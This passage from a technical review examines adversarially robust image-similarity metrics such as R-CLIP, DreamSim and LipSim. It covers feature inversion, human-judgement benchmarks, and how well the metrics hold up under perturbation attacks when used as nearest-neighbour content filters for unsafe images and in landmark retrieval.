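These checks make gradient masking unlikely. The scores under attack are still upper bounds, because none of the encoders has a robustness proof like LipSim's. The attacks also alter only the reference image, and an attacker who can alter the candidates, or all three images at once, might lower the scores further.

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (November 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues propose judging robustness without any attack. They compute how strongly each pixel affects a model's output, reduce both this sensitivity map and the image to outlines, and measure how well the two sets coincide. They hypothesize that sensitivity follows the visible structure of the picture in a robust model and is scattered in a fragile one.

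Their test included four of the encoders from the similarity work, used as ImageNet classifiers rather than as metrics. Under PGD at 8/255, TeCoA with ConvNeXt-B ranked above TeCoA with ViT-B/16, followed by FARE with the same two backbones. The four ranked in the same order on NIGHTS under the ℓ∞ attack. Across all seven encoders tested, the new score ordered 80% of pairs the same way as PGD when computed from photographs of faces, and 77% when computed from photographs of places, compared with the 50% expected from random ordering.

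PGD and the new attack-free score disagreed most about a bigger TeCoA encoder, ViT-L/14, which PGD ranked first and the new score usually ranked fifth. On NIGHTS, the TeCoA-trained ViT-L/14 that Croce and colleagues tested scored 74.9% under attack, less than any of the three smaller TeCoA encoders. An encoder's robustness as a classifier is therefore an imperfect guide to its robustness as a metric, and the attack-free score would need to be tested on similarity judgements before anyone relied on it for them.

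### Why agreement on clean images might rise

Robust training improved the encoders' agreement with people, even though it lowered the same encoders' accuracy as classifiers. Croce and colleagues hypothesize that this is because it changes which features the encoders rely on. An ordinary encoder uses any pattern that helped in its original training, including faint ones that people cannot see. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such patterns because an attacker can change them within the budget. The remaining features should be ones that only a visible change can alter, and these are more likely to carry meaning for a person.

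They cite earlier studies of image classifiers as support. Robust classifiers have gradients that people can interpret and, like people, they rely more on an object's shape than on its texture, whereas ordinary classifiers rely more on texture. These findings make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't link the suppression of particular features to better answers on NIGHTS. A direct test would measure how texture and shape affect each encoder's choices on the triplets where robust training changed the answer.

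### Recovering images from embeddings

The team's own evidence about what the encoders represent comes from inversion, which runs an encoder backwards. Two different images can have the same embedding direction, and feature inversion searches for such twins. It takes the embedding of a photograph, starts from a plain grey image with faint noise, and changes the pixels over 500 APGD steps to maximise

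sim(x̂, x) = cos( φ(x̂), φ(x) )

where x is the photograph and x̂ the image under construction. The search sees only the embedding φ(x), which for ConvNeXt-B is a list of 640 numbers.

With ordinary CLIP, the result looks like coloured noise, but with R-CLIP_F the subject, colours and layout of the photograph come back, sometimes including small lettering. The results differ because the search is an adversarial attack that allows much larger changes to the image, with an ℓ2 length of up to 100 instead of 3. Faint patterns move an ordinary encoder's embedding a long way, so the search reaches its target with patterns that mean nothing to a person. After robust training, faint patterns hardly move the embedding, and the search can succeed only by building up large, visible structures like those in the photograph.

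Croce and colleagues checked this impression on 100 photographs by having each encoder rate the images recovered with the others. CLIP gives its own noise images a similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but DINO, an ordinary encoder trained separately, gives them 0.07. DINO gives R-CLIP_F's images 0.43 and R-CLIP_T's 0.49, so the images recovered with these two encoders resemble the originals in ways that an outside model can detect.

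When the starting noise changes, R-CLIP_F yields slightly different images, some of them shifted or mirrored. The team interprets this as a human-like insensitivity to details without meaning. It may equally be a limitation, because people easily notice when a picture is mirrored, and the direction an object faces matters in some uses of the metric.

Text inversion uses a caption's embedding in place of the photograph's, so it works only for CLIP and its robust versions, whose image embeddings share a space with text embeddings. With the robust encoders, it produces recognisable features of famous paintings and public figures, which is evidence that CLIP memorised them in its original training. The images are less realistic than those from feature inversion, and the team suspects the modality gap is the cause. CLIP's image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions, so no natural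 image has an embedding that matches a caption's.

Ordinary CLIP can also produce recognisable images without robust training. When the team optimised 32 randomly altered views of the image together, it produced something interpretable from a caption, though with more noise. A pattern that must work after shifts, cut-outs and colour changes can't be fragile. But the result then describes an average over many views rather than the metric people would use.

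Inversion supports the first half of the hypothesis, that robust embeddings depend on visible structure. It provides little evidence about the second half, because an encoder could respond only to visible structure and still weigh it differently from a person.

### Tests beyond NIGHTS and BAPPS

THINGS, a dataset of everyday objects, tests a different kind of judgement. People see three images from different categories and pick the odd one out, so guessing scores 33.3%. If robust training brought CLIP closer to human perception in general, scores should rise here too. CLIP scored 50.7%, R-CLIP_F 51.2% and R-CLIP_T 48.1%. FARE's gain is negligible, and TeCoA, the better method on NIGHTS, lost 2.6 points. The clean gain seems limited to comparing variants of one scene or patch, and does not extend to judging which kinds of object belong together. DreamSim's ensemble scored 47.5%, so training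 on NIGHTS choices does not help much with such judgements either.

Other research on robust networks and human vision supports the same conclusion. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) built on the finding that a natural video follows a straighter path in human visual representations than in raw pixels. They measured straightness in a network by computing the average angle between successive frame-to-frame changes in its representation.

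Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than ordinary ones, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. Networks made robust to blur, noise or small shifts did not show the effect, which suggests that worst-case training in particular matters. The effect also did not carry over to networks that segment images or predict video frames. Adversarial training can make a network more human-like in one measurable respect, but the benefit depends on the task, as it does for CLIP on NIGHTS and THINGS.

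In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning made a transformer more robust with little change in its features. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, but the features they extracted from a late layer matched between sharp and blurred images about as well as before. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis about CLIP because, despite the title, they trained on ordinary blur and noise, which push a network to change its features much less than perturbations computed to fool it do.

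### The leading metrics in 2026

DreamSim still has the best NIGHTS score in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (September 2026), where the proposed observer model scores about the same as DISTS. But DreamSim is one of the easiest metrics to fool, with less than 1% of its answers correct under attack. R-CLIP_F with LoRA is more robust and uses one encoder instead of three, though its agreement with human judgements on clean images is 0.9 points lower than DreamSim's.

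A newer kind of metric lets the user specify which aspect of similarity matters, such as colour, pose or lighting. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million human judgements on such aspects and used them to tune a vision-language model to produce the metric TPIPS. On their odd-one-out test, two people agree 67.5% of the time. TPIPS agreed with people about 64.7% of the time, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.4%. DreamSim, which cannot take the aspect into account, agreed with them 50.5% of the time. TPIPS also outperformed its baselines on benchmarks of overall similarity, but it needs much more computation than DreamSim.

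The main TPIPS experiments include no adversarial perturbations, and the metric isn't trained to resist them. One version compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. The team recommends TPIPS as a differentiable signal for training image generators, which relies on the same gradients that an APGD attack needs.

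## Using the metric for image retrieval and content filtering

An operator can build a content filter from a similarity metric without training a classifier. The operator collects a pool of labelled images, and the filter gives each new image (the query) the label of the most similar image in the pool. In their talk slides, Croce and colleagues describe this as checking whether the query is more similar to the unsafe images or to the safe ones. Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.78 to its closest unsafe image and 0.71 to its closest safe one, so the filter labels it unsafe. If a perturbation moves the query's embedding so that these values become 0.72 and 0.75, the filter labels the query safe and lets it through.

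For their main test, the team built a pool of 1,500 images, taking 500 from each of three classes of a public dataset. Neutral images served as the safe class, pornographic images as the unsafe class, and suggestive images as a buffer class for queries whose classification is uncertain. All test queries came from outside the pool.

The attacker in this test knows the encoder but not the image pool. Croce and colleagues consider this realistic because many retrieval systems use public encoders such as CLIP but keep their image pools private. The perturbation budget is 8/255, twice that used in training and in the NIGHTS tests.

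### Unsafe images, with and without attack

The table gives the percentage of images that each metric puts in the correct class. The CLIP encoders are ConvNeXt-B.

| Metric | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
| DreamSim ensemble | 95.6 | 5.4 | 88.6 | 0.8 |
| R-CLIP_F | 92.2 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 50.6 |
| R-CLIP_T | 79.0 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 |
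| R-CLIP_F with LoRA | 85.0 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 57.1 |
| R-DINO_F | 84.4 | 67.1 | 80.2 | 54.6 |
| LipSim (margin 0.5) | 65.8 | 26.2 | 69.2 | 35.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 7.0 |

R-CLIP_F matches ordinary CLIP on clean unsafe images and recognises about eighteen times as many as CLIP does under attack. DreamSim is 3.4 points better than R-CLIP_F on clean unsafe images but almost useless under attack. LipSim and R-LPIPS miss more than a third of clean unsafe images, so few operators would choose them for their robustness.

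The table counts an unsafe image in the buffer class as an error, although an operator could send such images to a human reviewer. Under attack, R-CLIP_F labels 18.6% of unsafe images safe and puts 6.4% in the buffer class, so with a reviewer the filter would stop 81.4% of them. Ordinary CLIP labels 89.0% of attacked unsafe images safe. On clean images R-CLIP_F does worse, labeling 1.2% of unsafe images safe, compared with 0.2% for both CLIP and DreamSim.

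An attacker may instead want the filter to reject harmless images, for example to get someone else's pictures removed. R-CLIP_F resists this attack much less well, recognising only 50.6% of safe images and labelling 34.2% unsafe. Croce and colleagues consider disguised unsafe images the more relevant threat, which makes sense for someone cleaning a training set. On a platform where a false alarm deletes a user's photograph, attacks on safe images matter just as much.

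### The LAION detector

A detector built on CLIP has helped clean a public training set, LAION-5B, which is one of the largest collections of image–text pairs. After links to child sexual abuse material were found in the collection, its maintainers removed links that matched hashes of known material. They also ran the LAION NSFW ("not safe for work") detector, which feeds the embedding from a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder into a small classifier trained on 240,000 examples. The detector filtered out 176 million images, about 3% of the collection.

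Croce and colleagues attacked the LAION detector's encoder at 8/255 without using the classifier. They compared the detector with nearest-neighbour filters, leaving out the buffer class because the detector has only two labels. They also combined the detector with R-CLIP_F and rejected an image if either classified it as unsafe. The figures are again percentages.

| Detector | Unsafe caught, clean | Unsafe caught, attacked | Safe passed, clean | Safe passed, attacked |
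|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6 | 28.2 | 98.2 | 13.1 |
| CLIP | 99.4 | 4.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| R-CLIP_F | 98.4 | 82.8 | 92.2 | 56.4 |
| LAION detector and R-CLIP_F | 99.8 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 9.3 |

On clean unsafe images, the nearest-neighbour filters perform almost as well as the LAION detector, using a pool of 1,000 images that is less than 1% the size of the detector's training data. Under attack, the LAION detector misses most unsafe images, and it misses all of them when the attacker also knows its classifier.

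The 91.0% for the joined detectors is a conservative estimate for this kind of attack. The team attacked each detector separately and counted an unsafe image as missed only if both attacks succeeded. This let the attacker use a different perturbation for each detector, although a real image can carry only one. Even if the LAION detector caught nothing, the pair would still catch the 82.8% that R-CLIP_F catches alone.

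The pair rejects any image that either detector flags, so an attacker can get a safe image rejected by fooling only one of them. As a result, the pair passes 9.3% of safe images under attack, fewer than either detector alone.

### What the false alarms cost

The pair also rejects more safe images when nobody attacks, and this affects many images because little of the material on the web is unsafe. If 3% of a million unperturbed images were unsafe, the filter would have 30,000 images to catch and would need to accept the other 970,000. If the test rates carry over, the higher rejection rate would apply to all 970,000 safe images.

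| Detector | Unsafe images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 29,880 | 17,460 |
| R-CLIP_F | 29,520 | 75,660 |
| LAION detector and R-CLIP_F | 29,940 | 100,880 |

Without attackers, adding R-CLIP_F to the LAION detector is not worthwhile. It catches 60 more unsafe images but discards 83,420 more harmless ones, or about 1,390 for each additional unsafe image caught. The gain of 60 is also uncertain, because it is based on a difference of 0.2 percentage points in a small test set.

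The number of harmless images flagged for each extra unsafe image caught falls quickly once some of the unsafe images carry perturbations. If 1,000 of the 30,000 unsafe images do, the pair catches 686 more than the LAION detector alone and flags about 120 harmless images for each extra catch. If all 30,000 do, it catches 18,840 more and flags between four and five harmless images for each. An operator therefore needs an estimate of how common such attacks are, which the experiments cannot provide.

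Croce and colleagues think the loss of safe images is probably acceptable, given the harm that unsafe images could do in such an important dataset. That seems reasonable for a collection of billions of images, as long as the false alarms are not mainly one kind of picture, such as medical or beach photographs. The researchers did not break the false alarms down by subject, and they describe the joined detector as a proof of concept.

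Operators can also search with words instead of example images. A robust image encoder alone would not protect such a filter, because an attacker could target the text encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 text queries on MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs. After a change of one or two characters, ordinary CLIP found fewer of the right images and could return completely irrelevant ones. Models with a robust text encoder did much better on the changed queries and only slightly worse than ordinary CLIP on unchanged ones.

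### Firearms

Croce and colleagues repeated the filtering experiment with pictures of guns. The unsafe queries came from three ImageNet classes (assault rifle, rifle and revolver) and the safe ones from ten others, including koalas, fire engines and desktop computers. The experiment had no buffer class, and its pool held 500 gun pictures and 500 pictures of animals and common objects, all from Flickr.

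R-CLIP_F recognised 98.0% of the gun images when clean and 92.4% under attack at 8/255. The attack reduced ordinary CLIP's rate from 99.1% to 9.9% and DreamSim's from 98.2% to 19.5%. R-CLIP_F also recognised slightly more of the safe images than CLIP did, 85.8% against 83.6%, but still flagged about one in seven.

The 92.4% probably overstates the robust encoders' performance, because the queries came from ImageNet's training set and the encoders had been trained to resist perturbations on those same images. The 75.0% in the pornography test is a better guide to how they perform on images from elsewhere.

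### Finding the same landmark

The metric can also find pictures with the same subject as the query. The standard tests are revised versions of the Oxford and Paris datasets, where the task is to find other photographs of the same landmark. Each has 70 queries, with pools of about 5,000 images for Oxford and 6,300 for Paris. An attacker might perturb a picture so that a search for its source finds nothing related. Here too the attack needs no access to the pool, and the perturbation budget is 4/255.

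The score is mean average precision. For each correct image in the ranked results, the precision is the share of images down to that rank that are correct. The average of these precisions is the query's score, and the mean over all queries is the final score. If a query has two correct images and the metric ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the query scores 0.75. The table shows the scores as percentages for the medium difficulty level.

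| Metric | Oxford, clean | Oxford, attacked | Paris, clean | Paris, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| DreamSim ensemble | 44.5 | 0.8 | 69.4 | 3.2 |
| R-CLIP_F | 42.2 | 33.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| R-CLIP_T | 34.1 | 32.1 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| R-CLIP_F with LoRA | 34.6 | 33.4 | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| R-DINO_F | 33.0 | 30.6 | 57.5 | 54.0 |
| LipSim (margin 0.5) | 13.9 | 7.7 | 21.2 | 15.6 |
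| R-LPIPS | 7.5 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

R-CLIP_F keeps most of its score under attack, while CLIP and DreamSim lose nearly all of theirs. On clean images, R-CLIP_F scores 2.5 points below CLIP on Oxford and 10.5 points below it on Paris. On the hard level of Paris the gap is 14.8 points, with 37.2 for R-CLIP_F and 52.0 for CLIP. Croce and colleagues describe the degradation on clean images as small, which fits the Oxford result but not the Paris ones. Unlike on NIGHTS, robust training clearly lowers clean performance when the task is to recognise one building among thousands of photographs.

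The team also searched 15,000 random MS-COCO photographs for the nearest neighbours of sample queries. On clean queries, R-CLIP_F and DreamSim found neighbours of similar quality. After a 4/255 attack, R-CLIP_F still usually returned a picture with related content. These examples have no score, so they add little to the landmark results beyond a wider range of subjects.

### Choosing an encoder for retrieval

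FARE is the better choice for retrieval, although TeCoA gave the more robust metric on NIGHTS. With ConvNeXt-B, R-CLIP_F leads R-CLIP_T by 13.2 points on clean unsafe images and by 8.1 points on clean Oxford queries. The gap is far wider with ViT-B/16, where the FARE encoder recognises 94.8% of clean unsafe images, while the TeCoA encoder recognises 32.2% and labels 44.8% as safe. FARE probably does better because it stays closer to CLIP's original embeddings, while the ImageNet classes used by TeCoA do not cover unsafe images.

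Tuning with LoRA on NIGHTS is also a mistake for most retrieval uses. It lowers R-CLIP_F's clean detection of unsafe images from 92.2% to 85.0% and its clean Oxford score from 42.2 to 34.6. It slightly raises detection of attacked unsafe images, from 75.0% to 78.8%, but in the firearms test it lowers detection under attack from 92.4% to 68.4%. R-CLIP_T gains about two points on Oxford after tuning but remains well below untuned R-CLIP_F.

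In *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in metrics without robust training. Their benchmark combines 25 datasets from seven tasks, including choosing between two images, matching images with texts, and retrieving images of landmarks. They compared an ordinary CLIP encoder with the DreamSim version of the same architecture, ViT-B/32. DreamSim did better on image comparisons, averaging 85.7% over three datasets against CLIP's 78.0%. It did worse on landmark retrieval, scoring 38.0 against CLIP's 43.8, averaged over both datasets and both levels of difficulty.

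Ghazanfari and colleagues then tuned CLIP on four of the tasks at once and called the result UniSim. It did better than CLIP on those tasks, but its retrieval score with ViT-B/32 was only 34.2. With the larger ViT-L/14, the score fell from 45.5 to 25.1. They conclude that learning a perceptual metric often overfits to the training task. Croce co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check, but it covers many more models and tasks than the robustness work does.

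Training on NIGHTS may be especially poor preparation for landmark search, because people judged its triplets partly by pose and layout. Two photographs of the same cathedral from different streets differ in both, but a good retrieval metric must still rate them as similar. Neither group tested this explanation.

### Larger pools, better-informed attackers and ordinary edits

The pornography pool was small because the team did not want to store many such images on its servers. Croce and colleagues expect a larger pool to improve the results. This is plausible with respect to coverage, because a nearest-neighbour filter labels every query, even one that resembles nothing in the pool, and more examples would make such queries rarer.

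A large collection also makes it harder to find copies of particular images. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, searched for altered copies in a registry of 98,985 product images. An ordinary OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 encoder ranked the right original first for 86.4% of queries. But when they set the similarity threshold so that only one comparison in ten million would produce a false match, it detected 35.6%, while DINOv2 detected 65.0%.

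General-purpose encoders respond to what a picture shows, so two different photographs of similar products can be mistaken for copies. Even a strict threshold that gives one false match in ten million comparisons would produce about one false match for every ten queries in a pool of a million images. Croce and colleagues' largest scored retrieval test used a pool of 6,300, and their results don't show how R-CLIP_F would behave at such a threshold.

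They also did not test an attacker who knows the pool. The LAION detector scored 28.2% against an attacker who did not know its classifier and 0% against one who did, so secrecy can account for much of a measured score. The attack in the pornography test also appears not to have been the strongest possible, since the TeCoA encoder with ViT-B/16 recognised more unsafe images under attack (36.8%) than without it (32.2%). A more capable attacker might reduce R-CLIP_F's score well below 75.0%.

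People also crop, compress and recolour pictures without meaning to fool anyone. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that nearly every method they tested still worked after compression and rescaling, but the results differed sharply after cropping. When only the central 70% of each side remained (about half the picture), a small DINOv2 encoder still ranked the right original first for 91% of queries. PDQ, a hash that several companies use to share lists of known images, did so for none. Almost every method failed on images pasted into a screenshot, and the best found only 18% of them.

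Ordinary edits also reduce classification accuracy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues applied nine kinds of edit to the inputs of six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). The accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 65.1% under JPEG compression and to 59.0% under a blur that imitates frosted glass. Larger CLIP encoders were generally less stable than smaller ones.

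Liu and colleagues propose a remedy similar to FARE. They fine-tuned CLIP so that an edited image keeps nearly the same embedding as the unedited one. A second loss term keeps clean embeddings close to the original encoder's. Training on JPEG compression made the embeddings more stable and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. FARE trains on small changes to each pixel, so its training does not cover edits such as cropping, which changes most pixels by far more.

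Neither 2026 study reports results for the R-CLIP encoders. Adversarial training may have made them more stable under compression, or it may have made them less tolerant of cropping than ordinary encoders. An operator should measure both before relying on R-CLIP_F, and also test perturbed images after compression, since many sites recompress uploaded images.
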